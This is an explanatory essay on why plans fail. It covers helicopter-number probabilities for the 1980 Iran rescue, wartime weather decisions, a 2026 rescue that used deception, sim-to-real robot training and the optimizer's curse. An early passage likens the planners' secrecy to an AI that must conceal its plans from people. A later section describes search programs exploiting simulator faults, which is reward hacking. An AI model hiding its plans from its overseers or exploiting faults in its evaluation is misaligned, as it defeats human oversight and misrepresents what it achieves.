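The force discovered the weather by flying into it. A warning from a plane flying ahead would have been especially useful because it would have let the commander call the helicopters back and try again on another night.

Hiding the plan therefore made it more likely to fail during execution. The reviewers noted that the secrecy worked, since the force reached Desert One without giving the mission away, and they could not tell how far the planners could have relaxed it before someone noticed. An AI that had to conceal its plans from people would face a similar choice. Rehearsals, test flights and questions to mechanics all reduce surprises, but each gives someone another chance to become suspicious.

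### How many helicopters were enough

The planners settled on eight helicopters after studying 18 months of reliability records for the whole RH-53D fleet. Suppose that each helicopter has a probability $p$ of arriving fit to continue, and that the failures are independent, so that trouble in one helicopter makes trouble in the others no more likely. If $n$ helicopters take off, the chance that at least six arrive fit is

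$$\sum_{k=6}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is 90 percent, eight helicopters are enough 96 percent of the time. If $p$ is 75 percent, eight are enough only 68 percent of the time, and it takes eleven to raise the figure to 97 percent. These values of $p$ are illustrative. Five of the eight helicopters arrived fit, but one flight is too little evidence to establish the true rate. A planner who models $p$ as 90 percent when it is really 75 percent will consider eight helicopters very safe, but will have nearly one chance in three of falling short.

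The reviewers estimated that an unconstrained planner would have asked for at least 10 helicopters under the task force's combat rules, 11 in the most likely case, and up to 12 based on peacetime records. The Nimitz could have carried a few more helicopters than it did, and Desert One had enough fuel for at least 10. Apart from secrecy, the reviewers found no practical obstacle to launching 11.

Eight helicopters had seemed a comfortable number at first. Planners had raised the number from four to six, then seven, then eight, but the assault force kept growing too, so much of the added capacity went to carrying more people and equipment and less of it was left in reserve. Woods's law of stretched systems describes this tendency to use up added capacity instead of keeping it as a margin.

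The calculation also assumes that helicopters fail for unrelated reasons, and dust breaks that assumption. A dust cloud can cause a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts or backups. Suppose that there is dust on one night in five. On a dusty night each helicopter has a 35 percent chance of arriving fit, and on a clear night it has an 85 percent chance. The average is still 75 percent, but the results change:

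| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six, independent failures | Chance of at least six, with dusty nights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 72% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
| 11 | 97% | 83% |
| 12 | 99% | 84% |

With eight helicopters, the force does slightly better if failures share a cause than if they are independent, because most nights are clear and helicopters fail less often than average on clear nights. But going from eight helicopters to eleven adds only 11 percentage points if failures share a cause, compared with 29 if they are independent, because a dusty night affects the spares too. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup unit didn't help because it had the same software fault as the main unit.

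In the real operation, the force probably lost only one helicopter to the dust. The blade warning came on before the helicopters reached the dust, and the reviewers did not link the cracked nut to the dust. But the dust delayed every helicopter that got through, and would have delayed three extra ones too. Using the transport planes as guides might have helped more than adding helicopters. The planes had navigators, infrared cameras and terrain-following radar, and could fly slowly enough to lead the helicopters. The reviewers thought that such guides would most likely have brought Helicopter 5 to Desert One and allowed the mission to proceed.

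Based on the same figures, if failures are independent, three extra helicopters are worth taking unless they reduce the chance of staying undetected by more than about 30 percent, for example from 90 percent to below 63 percent. When dusty nights are included, that threshold falls to about 13 percent. A planner who overlooks shared causes of failure will therefore accept too much risk of detection in exchange for spares.

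Holloway's group agreed unanimously that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that even all of its proposed changes together could not have guaranteed success. But it concluded that more helicopters and better preparation for bad weather would have made success more likely, though it did not estimate by how much.

### Storms in 1944

The Normandy landings in June 1944 depended on the weather, and the chief forecaster, James Stagg, briefed the Allied commanders in person. General Eisenhower had chosen 5 June, one of the few days that month with suitable tides and moonlight. Early on 4 June, Stagg forecast strong winds and low cloud for the next day, so Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day. That evening Stagg predicted a short improvement, and Eisenhower decided to land on 6 June.

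The advice could easily have been different, because some of the American forecasters had wanted to keep to 5 June. The weather on 6 June was still rough. Off Omaha Beach, one battalion launched 29 amphibious tanks and 27 sank. However, the Germans had fewer weather reports from the Atlantic, and many of their commanders thought a landing in such conditions was unlikely. Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home to Germany. The Allied forecast reached only two days ahead, but it gave the Allies a large advantage because it was better than the enemy's.

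If Eisenhower had let those days pass, the next suitable tides would have come around 19 June. A gale began in the English Channel that day and lasted about three days. When he made his decision, the gale was 15 days away, which is close to the limit of forecasting that most meteorologists accept today. Nobody in 1944 could forecast nearly that far ahead, so his choice of 6 June avoided the gale only by luck.

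The gale hit the two artificial harbours, called Mulberries, that the Allies had towed across the Channel in pieces. It wrecked the American harbour off Omaha Beach beyond repair and damaged the British one at Arromanches. The harbours could fail together because they stood on the same stretch of coast and faced the same storm. But the Allies could also land supplies without a harbour, by running ships aground at high tide and unloading them onto the sand when the water went out. By the end of June, the Americans were landing more over the open beaches than they had landed before the gale.

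In December 1944, Admiral William Halsey took the US Third Fleet into a typhoon east of the Philippines. The storm could in principle have been found, but few ships or aircraft were reporting the weather in that part of the ocean, and Halsey's forecaster placed its centre much too far away. Halsey was also reluctant to leave the area because he wanted to refuel his destroyers and return in time to support American troops on the island of Mindoro. On 18 December three destroyers sank and nearly 800 men died. The storm also wrecked about 146 aircraft.

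A court of inquiry gave Halsey most of the blame, for errors of judgement under the stress of war. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later warned his officers against relying too much on outside forecasts when their own barometers and the state of the sea showed danger. Halsey had some of the evidence he needed on board his own ships, but he was working to a deadline. The following June, his fleet ran into another typhoon.

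### The Iran rescue of April 2026

In April 2026, American forces on another rescue mission in Iran had aircraft that could not take off, but this mission succeeded. An Iranian missile had brought down an F-15E fighter on 3 April, during a war between the two countries. Rescuers picked up the pilot within hours, but the second crew member, a weapons officer, hid in the mountains for about two days.

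Altman and Newdick (2026) report in *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* that the planners considered at least four ways to reach the officer. Low cloud counted against flying in by helicopter, as did intelligence suggesting that the Iranians expected it. The planners therefore sent two large MC-130 transport planes to an airstrip on farmland ten miles from him. The planes carried small helicopters in pieces, which the troops could assemble in about 15 minutes and fly to the ridge where he was hiding.

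This part of the plan worked, but afterwards the transports could not leave, and accounts of the cause differ. A US official told Reuters that the planes had suffered a mechanical failure (Arab News, *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course*, 2026). Military officials cited in The Irish Times' *‘We got him’* (2026) said the nose gear of at least one plane had stuck in sandy dirt, and President Trump also spoke of wet, sandy ground. In September, Slayton's *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops inside Iran* (2026) also attributed the problem to deep sand. The sand explanation has more support. If it is right, the failure was partly a modelling error, because somebody had judged that the strip would bear the planes.

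The ground was also a common cause of failure, since both transports needed the same strip. Another pair of heavy transports might have got stuck as well. After efforts to free the wheels failed, the commanders sent three lighter aircraft that could use small airfields, and these took everyone out in stages. The Americans then blew up both transports and four small helicopters to keep Iran from capturing them. Fortune (2026) reported no casualties from the mission apart from the airman's injuries.

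The rescuers in 2026 also hid their plan differently. The 1980 planners had kept their force small and silent, but the second rescue in 2026 involved 155 aircraft, many of which flew over other parts of Iran to mislead the Iranians about where the search was. Trump said the Iranians were looking in seven different places. The CIA also spread a false story that Americans had already found the officer and were moving him. Relying on deception let the commanders keep plenty of aircraft available, whereas secrecy had discouraged Eagle Claw's planners from adding even three helicopters.

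Deception on this scale was possible partly because the two countries were already at war. In 1980 the United States wanted to avoid starting a war, and the captors could have killed the hostages if they had seen 155 aircraft coming. The 2026 task was also smaller, since the force had to collect one man from a mountain rather than dozens of hostages from a city. The 2026 rescue therefore doesn't prove that Eagle Claw's planners should have done the same, but it shows that a force with suitable reserves can survive the failure of an essential part of its plan. The rescue also depended on luck, because the stranded troops waited for hours and no large Iranian force reached them.

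### How much was removable, and how often plans fail

A better planner could have obtained most of the information missing from these operations, but in several cases only by spending time or accepting a greater risk of discovery. Someone on the American side had the dust table, the blade records and the news of clear air at Desert One. Better reconnaissance could have located Halsey's typhoon, and a test of the wet ground might have shown that the airstrip was too soft. The June gale is the clearest case of something nobody could have known when the decision was made.

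But even a planner who knew the true breakdown rate and had a perfect forecast of the dust would have needed spare aircraft and another suitable night.

These cases can't show how often military plans fail, because historians and investigators choose interesting operations, and disasters usually are interesting. Suppose that 60 out of 100 operations run into a serious breakdown or bad weather, that 10 of those 60 fail, and that the other 40 operations go smoothly. Five out of six operations that ran into trouble still succeeded, but someone who studies only the 10 failures will find serious trouble in every one and may conclude that such trouble usually ruins a plan.

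Successful operations also tend to leave less evidence of what went wrong. *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (Vergun, 2026), an official article on the 2026 rescue, gives the number of aircraft involved but doesn't mention the ones that got stuck. Investigators of a failure, by contrast, have an incentive to look for what went wrong. Holloway's group acknowledged that the statistics available beforehand may have made eight helicopters look like a sensible compromise, and that anyone investigating afterwards would almost inevitably gather new data showing why eight was too few. If Helicopter 2 had not sprung a leak and the hostages had come home, hardly anyone would have examined the other two losses so closely.

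## Why behaviour learned in simulation fails on real robots, and what helps

The force that flew to Desert One in 1980 had never rehearsed the whole plan together, partly because a rehearsal might have revealed it. A planner that could rehearse in simulation would avoid this problem and could repeat the rehearsal millions of times. Roboticists routinely train robots in simulation, so their results show how well such practice prepares a machine for the real world.

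*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an hour of practice on a real robot takes the robot, an operator and someone to put everything back in place afterwards. A simulated robot can fall over without breaking, and modern simulators run thousands of robots at once. Most training in simulation uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for progress and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes training the racing drone Swift on 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

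### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to many separate mismatches. Several of these mismatches caused problems for a racing drone that a team from Delft University of Technology entered in a 2025 competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone in detail.

- **Contact and friction:** When a gripper closes on a real object, both surfaces deform slightly, and the object may stick, slip or come loose. Simulators often reduce the contact to a few points or springs, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality.
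- **Flexible parts:** The Delft drone's camera sat on a flexible plastic mount, and its angle often shifted after a knock or a repair.
- **Batteries:** Swift's motors turned at different speeds on the same command, depending on the battery's voltage, so its designers had to simulate the battery too.
- **Delays:** Most simulated motors deliver the requested force immediately. Real motors take time to respond, which can make fast movements jerky or unstable.
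- **Sensors:** The Delft drone turned so sharply that its accelerometer reached its limit of 16 g. The readings became badly wrong, the drone lost track of its position, and it crashed several times.
- **Wear:** Gears loosen and materials tire with use, so a robot's movements may drift or begin to vibrate.

Engineers could remove most of these errors by measuring things such as the camera's angle or the battery's voltage. Air turbulence is an exception because it is chaotic, so no simulator could reproduce it exactly. Engineers also leave out known details because a more detailed simulation runs more slowly and gives the robot less practice.

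### Why a wrong simulator can be good enough

Aljalbout and colleagues give formulas for both the reality gap and the performance gap. For the way things move, the reality gap is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an action, and $T$ gives the probability of each next situation. $D$ measures how much the simulated probabilities differ from the real ones, and the formula averages this difference over situations and actions from the real world. A similar formula applies to the sensors.

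The performance gap concerns one policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

$J$ is the expected return, which is the total reward that the policy earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A standard result called the simulation lemma connects the two gaps. In a simple version, the simulator produces the wrong next situation with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the task takes $H$ steps, and $J$ is the chance of success. The simulation and reality then stay in agreement for the whole task with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, so the performance gap can be no larger than

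$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

This limit is often too loose to be useful. The Delft drone's control network issued 500 commands a second, and its most reliable version needed at least 23 seconds for two laps, or more than 11,000 steps. If the simulator were wrong only once in a thousand steps, the formula would still allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points. This version completed 88 percent of 43 real flights and about 90 percent of simulated ones. The close match was partly luck, because most of the real failures came from hardware faults and development problems that the simulation did not include. But the formula is loose mainly because it treats any disagreement as a failure, even though a drone that drifts two centimetres from its predicted path can steer back.

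Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, state a condition under which an inaccurate simulator still produces the best possible policy. The best action in the simulator must also be the best in reality in every situation, but the simulator can be wrong about how good that action is. Suppose a simulator gives a firm grip a 99 percent chance of success and a light grip 80 percent, while the real figures are 85 and 60 percent. The performance gap for the firm grip is 14 percentage points, but the firm grip is still the better choice.

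Engineers usually adjust a simulator to make its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't always improve the policies trained in it. Anand and colleagues propose adjusting the simulator according to how well those policies perform in the real world, though they have demonstrated this only on simple simulated examples. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a related finding that a model works better when it is most accurate near the situations a good policy reaches than when it is equally accurate everywhere.

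### Training in many simulations at once

Domain randomisation needs very little real-world data. Engineers train one policy in many simulations with different values for friction, weight and delay, rather than looking for the correct values, and hope that the real robot will behave like one of the simulations. This is the robotic version of Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of building a device that works under any of its designer's ten best guesses.

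*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how the AI company OpenAI automated the choice of values for simulation settings such as friction. Training began in a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. A program then moved one setting to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly. The policy also had a memory, which OpenAI's researchers thought would let it work out how a particular hand was behaving during a trial and adjust.

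They measured the effect on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to 50, without dropping it. They tried each policy ten times on the real hand.

| How the researchers chose the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
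| Automatically, with much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had almost the same score in simulation, but the second did about five times as well in reality. Someone choosing by simulated score alone would have picked the worse policy. The simulated test slightly favoured the first policy because it used the hand-set ranges on which that policy had trained.

Randomised images mattered even more for the vision system. Without them, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees in reality. With them, the error was about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 in reality.

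OpenAI reported that the hand solved the full puzzle in 60 percent of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20 percent when it took 26, the hardest case. By then the policy had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, because domain randomisation uses computing in place of measurements. The training took several months on 64 graphics processors and nearly 30,000 processor cores.

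It can also make a robot more cautious than it needs to be, because a policy that must work on every surface can't take full advantage of the one it is on. The Delft team's fastest network was trained with narrower ranges for many settings than its most reliable one, although the two also had different rewards.

### Bringing measurements into the simulator

Engineers can instead fit the simulator to the real robot. They record how the robot moves, run the same commands in simulation, and adjust the simulated weights, friction and delays until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. A few recordings may be enough, provided they contain the information needed to set these values.

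Suppose a robot slowly pushes a block across a table at a steady speed. The force it needs is $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ is the block's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.3 and a 3-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2 both need 5.9 newtons. However long the robot pushed this way, it couldn't tell which block it had, but lifting the block once would reveal its mass.

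The Delft team used fitting to find the angle of its drone's camera. After a crash or repair, the drone flew the track with one of the safer networks. A program then tried different angles until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the recorded images as closely as possible. In a test on real flight data, the program started with each angle two degrees off, and after 40 tries its estimate was close to an independent calibration.

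Sometimes no setting makes the simulator match, because its equations leave something out. Engineers can then train a second model to predict the remaining error and add this correction to the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift in four steps:

1. They trained a first policy in the ordinary simulator.
2. They flew the real drone round the track for about 50 seconds, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position.
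3. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position, and fitted models to the differences.
4. They added the models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap, whereas Swift's policy could. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift's policy had used real flight data. The other methods improved when given the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift's reliably completed the track.

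Fifty seconds of flight is very little data, but collecting it required a motion-capture system. The correction also depended on the drone, the track and even the lighting, so a change in any of them could require new flights. Repeating the whole process brought almost no further improvement.

A fourth approach trains the policy on simulated and real data together. The Delft team trained its gate detector on seven artificial images for every real one. Ye and colleagues describe a general move in robot training towards such mixtures, which also include human videos and ordinary text and images. Real data still takes a lot of work to collect. *LocoManiLab* (2026) collected 50 real demonstrations per task for its hardware tests. Adding real data also doesn't guarantee good results. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) trained two policies on both simulated and real demonstrations of humanoid robots using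 tools to move or retrieve a ball. The better policy succeeded in four to six out of ten attempts, depending on the task, and the other in at most two.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It had one camera and could not use motion capture. During its fastest run, the forces on it sometimes fell outside the range the simulator would predict with its settings off by up to 30 percent, but it kept flying. The simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crashes poorly because it didn't accurately model errors in the vision system. It also didn't model the long camera cables, which bent under high thrust and corrupted the images until the team fixed the problem.

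The drone came third in a race between four AI drones because it could not detect the others and flew into one. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports races among several drones, some with a human pilot. After training in simulation, the policies entered these races with no extra training on real flights. However, the simulator already included real flight data, and 42 cameras around the arena tracked the drones, which removed most of the difficulty of sensing.

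Walking learned in simulation also transfers well to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulation with very robust four-legged walking on difficult ground and, more recently, two-legged walking. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote programs that directed a humanoid robot's walking and handling of objects. The best programs for two tasks succeeded in 93 and 67 percent of 15 trials on the real robot, close to their rates in simulation. The success rates of other programs fell more, mainly because the real robot followed commands for small movements less reliably and its contacts with objects differed from the simulated ones.

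*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) offers the most informative comparison for handling objects, because it ran the same policies in simulation and on a real robot without training them on any data from the real setup. A small 3D-printed arm had to put household objects in a bin, place them beside or between other objects, or slide them in a given direction. One of the five systems tested was an AI agent in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol planned the movements and a learned policy, Galaxea 0.5, handled the grasping.

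Three other projects give figures for both simulation and the real world. *Splat2Act* (2026) reconstructed a real office in simulation and trained a robot to pick up objects there. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent practised tasks in reconstructed scenes before trying them on a real robot. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) tested a flexible arm bent by tendons.

| Source | Task | Simulation | Hardware |
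|---|---|---|---|
| Bahnam and colleagues | Two laps, most reliable network | about 90% | 88% |
| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Grasping with a flexible arm | 73% | 76% |
| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Operating a switch with a flexible arm | 73% | 78% |
| *Splat2Act* | Picking up office objects, better policy | 67% | 64% |
| *Agentic RSR* | 18 tasks | 56% | 44% |
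| Hickok | Tabletop tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Hickok | Tabletop tasks, Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% |
| Hickok | Tabletop tasks, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The *Splat2Act* simulation figure, for example, comes from only 12 attempts. But the 31-point drop for GR00T N1.7 is too large to dismiss. Hickok attributes the low real-robot scores on the bin tasks largely to the real bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place.

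Policies can also perform worse in simulation than on real robots. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34 percent of simulated ones. According to Hickok, studies of this kind mostly use simulation to test policies trained on real data, so the simulator is the unfamiliar environment.

Simulation has been better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. Hickok's five systems ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. However, the bottom two were one success apart on the real arm. In *LocoManiLab*, three policies kept their overall order on a humanoid robot, but two of them swapped places at carrying a cup. An engineer can use a simulator to choose between designs, but still needs real trials to find out how often the chosen one will fail.

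### Why flying and walking came first

A drone in an indoor hall is fairly easy to describe. The Delft simulator summarised the drone's motors, propellers and aerodynamics in 30 numbers, which engineers can measure or randomise. The air is much the same on every flight. If the simulator is slightly wrong about the thrust, the control network can correct the resulting error two milliseconds later.

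Walking is harder because the feet touch the ground, but the ground mostly stays still. A robot that places one foot badly can often recover with the next step.

A robot handling objects has fewer such chances, because a cup that slips out of its gripper may break. Each new object also has its own shape, weight and surface. Hickok's benchmark needed 138 digital objects, all rigid, and those copied from real ones had to be adjusted to match. Cloth or dough would be harder still, since it can fold or stretch in countless ways and each change alters how the next grip will work. High scores on rigid objects are therefore weak evidence that a robot can do laundry or cook.

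However, soft parts in a robot can reduce the need for an accurate model of contact. The flexible arm did slightly better in reality than in simulation, and its designers think this is partly because it gives way when it touches something in a slightly wrong place. *Splat2Act* found that rubber fingertips also let some imprecise grasps succeed.

### What thinking can supply and what needs measuring

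Hickok's results partly separate the effects of intelligence from those of physical skill. In 60 simulated trials, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 35 percent of the time when it commanded the gripper directly. Its success rate rose to 67 percent when it wrote programs to locate objects and calculate the arm's movements, and to 85 percent when it also left grasping to Galaxea 0.5. Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded 53 percent of the time.

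The language model helped most with planning and unfamiliar objects. When the arm had to rotate an object to fit it into a tight space, the combined system succeeded in 75 percent of simulated trials, while no learned policy exceeded 17 percent. The combined system's success rate was only five points lower with completely new kinds of objects than with familiar ones, while the rates of the six best learned policies dropped by at least 30 points.

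On the real arm, the combined system failed in 16 of 45 trials, but never because it chose the wrong object. Five of the failures came from knocking the light bin. Weighing the real bin beforehand would have revealed how light it was, but more reasoning about the simulated bin would not have. A more capable agent might also have noticed the bin move and touched it more gently. The gap between simulated and real performance was larger for the combined system than for Galaxea 0.5 alone, at 20 points against 13. The combined system still succeeded more often on the real arm, 29 times against 24, though a difference that small could be chance.

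The arm also stood still while the language model was processing, and those pauses did not count towards the time limit. A typical attempt took more than three minutes, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5. Such delays are manageable when handling a block on a table but not when controlling a drone in flight.

AI agents can also improve the training itself. In *From Digital to Physical* (2026), agents revised how robots learned, which raised the average success rate on four tasks from 53 to 64 percent in simulation and from 51 to 68 percent on real robots. But this training used data from real robots, so the agents' revisions did not replace physical measurement.

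A simulator can also help a robot collect more useful real-world data. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target, but it failed in all six trials on a real robot arm. They then used the simulator to train policies that only had to push the puck around in varied ways, which needs less precision. The real arm ran these policies, and training on the resulting data enabled it to hit the target in all six trials. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, this method needs exponentially less real-world data than using the simulated policy directly or learning without a simulator. However, the robot must first be able to make mistakes that do little harm, which is easy when pushing a puck but was not possible on Ariane 5's first flight.

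## Why a harder search through a flawed model can mislead more

Training a robot in simulation is a kind of search, because the computer tries many policies and keeps the ones that score best. A planner that compares thousands of routes or factory layouts in a model is also searching. Even if the model is unbiased, meaning that its errors on any one plan average out to zero, the plan with the highest score is still likely to be one the model overrates, because an overestimate helps a plan reach the top.

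*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Its simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option expects an average gain of 0.85 but gains nothing.

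The effect is weaker when one option is clearly the best. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 if the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they lie three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for one standard deviation because of an error in their simulation.

### Better plans and bigger disappointments

In most searches the plans really do differ, so a wider search finds better ones. Suppose that the real values of the plans, $V$, follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model's errors, $X$, independently do the same. The planner sees only the estimate $U = V + X$ and picks the plan with the highest one. Half of the variation in the estimates comes from the errors, so on average half of any high estimate is error:

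$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

| Plans compared | Estimated value of the best-looking plan | Its real value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

More search therefore finds better plans, but those plans also fall further short of their estimated value. In a contest, the actual results may be all that matters, because a planner's larger shortfall doesn't help its opponent. A planner that compares a million plans ends up with one worth 3.4 on average, while an opponent who compares ten gets one worth 1.1.

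The disappointment does matter when the planner has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose an operation succeeds only if the plan is worth at least 3. The best-looking of 1,000 plans has an estimated value of 4.6, but its real value reaches 3 only about one time in six. A planner that relied on the estimate would go ahead with an operation that usually fails, when waiting might have been better.

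### The same bias in robot training

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means for robots that learn in simulation. Their central inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the settings of a policy, $\xi$ is the physical properties of one simulated world, such as its masses, friction and delays, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return in that world. $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is the policy's average return over the $n$ worlds in the training set. The left side is the average score of whichever policy scores highest in training. The right side is the highest average return that any single policy could achieve over all possible worlds. The difference between them is the simulation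 optimisation bias.

The bias can't be negative, because the winning policy's training score is on average at least as high as the real value of the best policy. The winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy on the training worlds, or it would not have won. The truly best policy's training score equals its real value on average, because nobody selected that policy for doing well on those particular worlds.

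Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a floor that is equally likely to be rough or slippery. Running earns 10 points on a rough floor and none on a slippery one, for an average of 5. Walking earns 6 on either. If the robot trains on a single floor, it learns to run when that floor is rough, scoring 10, and to walk when it is slippery, scoring 6. These training scores average 8, but no policy averages more than 6 across both floors, so the bias is 2 points. Because the robot learns to run half the time and to walk the other half, it actually earns 5.5 on average.

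The bias falls to 1 point with two training floors and to about 0.24 with ten, because a misleading run of rough floors becomes less likely. Muratore and colleagues proved in general that adding training worlds never increases the bias on average. They also built a training method that estimates how much better a policy could still become and stops when that amount is small. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

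The proof helps explain why domain randomisation works, but it assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulated floor is dry and the real one is covered in oil, adding more dry floors to the simulation will not help.

### Learners that exploit a simulator's faults

Some simulator errors are far larger than a bell curve would produce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of digital evolution programs that encountered such errors. These programs repeatedly copy the best designs with random changes.

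In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control program for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The overflow that destroyed the first Ariane 5 a year earlier happened by accident, but Feldt's program kept the designs that triggered an overflow because they scored best.

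William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new result broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Faults don't always keep turning up like this. Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures that at first gained speed by twitching, because the simulator calculated fast movements inaccurately. After he fixed this and a similar fault that affected jumping, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues also selected surprising stories from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how common such faults are.

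Even a rare fault can reverse the benefit of searching harder. Suppose, in the bell-curve example, that one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault that adds 20 to its estimate but nothing to its real value. A search through 1,000 plans usually misses the fault, and its winner is worth 2.1 on average. A search through 10,000 finds it most of the time, and the average real value drops to 1.1, no better than a search through ten. A search through a million always finds the fault, but about a hundred plans exploit it, and the best-looking of these is worth 1.8 on average. These figures also assume that plans exploiting the fault are otherwise ordinary, whereas Feldt's solutions would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

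### Discounting the estimates

A planner that knows how wrong its model tends to be can correct for the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the planner already knew about such plans. In the bell-curve example, this means halving every estimate. The planner then expects 2.3 from the plan that looks best out of 1,000, and gets 2.3 on average. This removes the average disappointment, however many plans the planner compares.

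Correcting each plan's estimate for its likely error can also lead to a better choice. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner should divide the estimate by $1+\sigma^2$. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 3 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and a more exotic plan has an estimate of 4 with $\sigma = 2$. The corrected estimates are 2.4 and 0.8, so the planner should choose the first plan, even though its original estimate was lower.

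When the errors come from having too little data, the size of the correction can be estimated from that same data. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derived a formula for this and tested it on an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 past observations. Every portfolio looked better than it was until the formula was applied, and the corrected figures were accurate enough to identify the best setting for the method that chose the portfolios. The formula worked because future returns in that test came from the same distribution as the past ones, which isn't guaranteed when a planner attempts something new.

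A planner that underestimates its errors will still overestimate the plan it chooses, and by more the harder it searches. Suppose it estimates the standard deviation of its errors as 0.5 when it is really 1. It predicts a value of 3.7 for the plan it ranks best out of 1,000 and gets 2.3. With a million plans, it predicts 5.5 and gets 3.4.

### Errors with heavy tails

The planner also needs an estimate of how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Wealth has heavy tails, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height doesn't, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably very tall.

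The same reasoning applies to an estimate that is the sum of a real value and an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered a planner that accepts only plans whose estimates exceed some threshold $t$. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails, the real values have much lighter ones, and the two are independent, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

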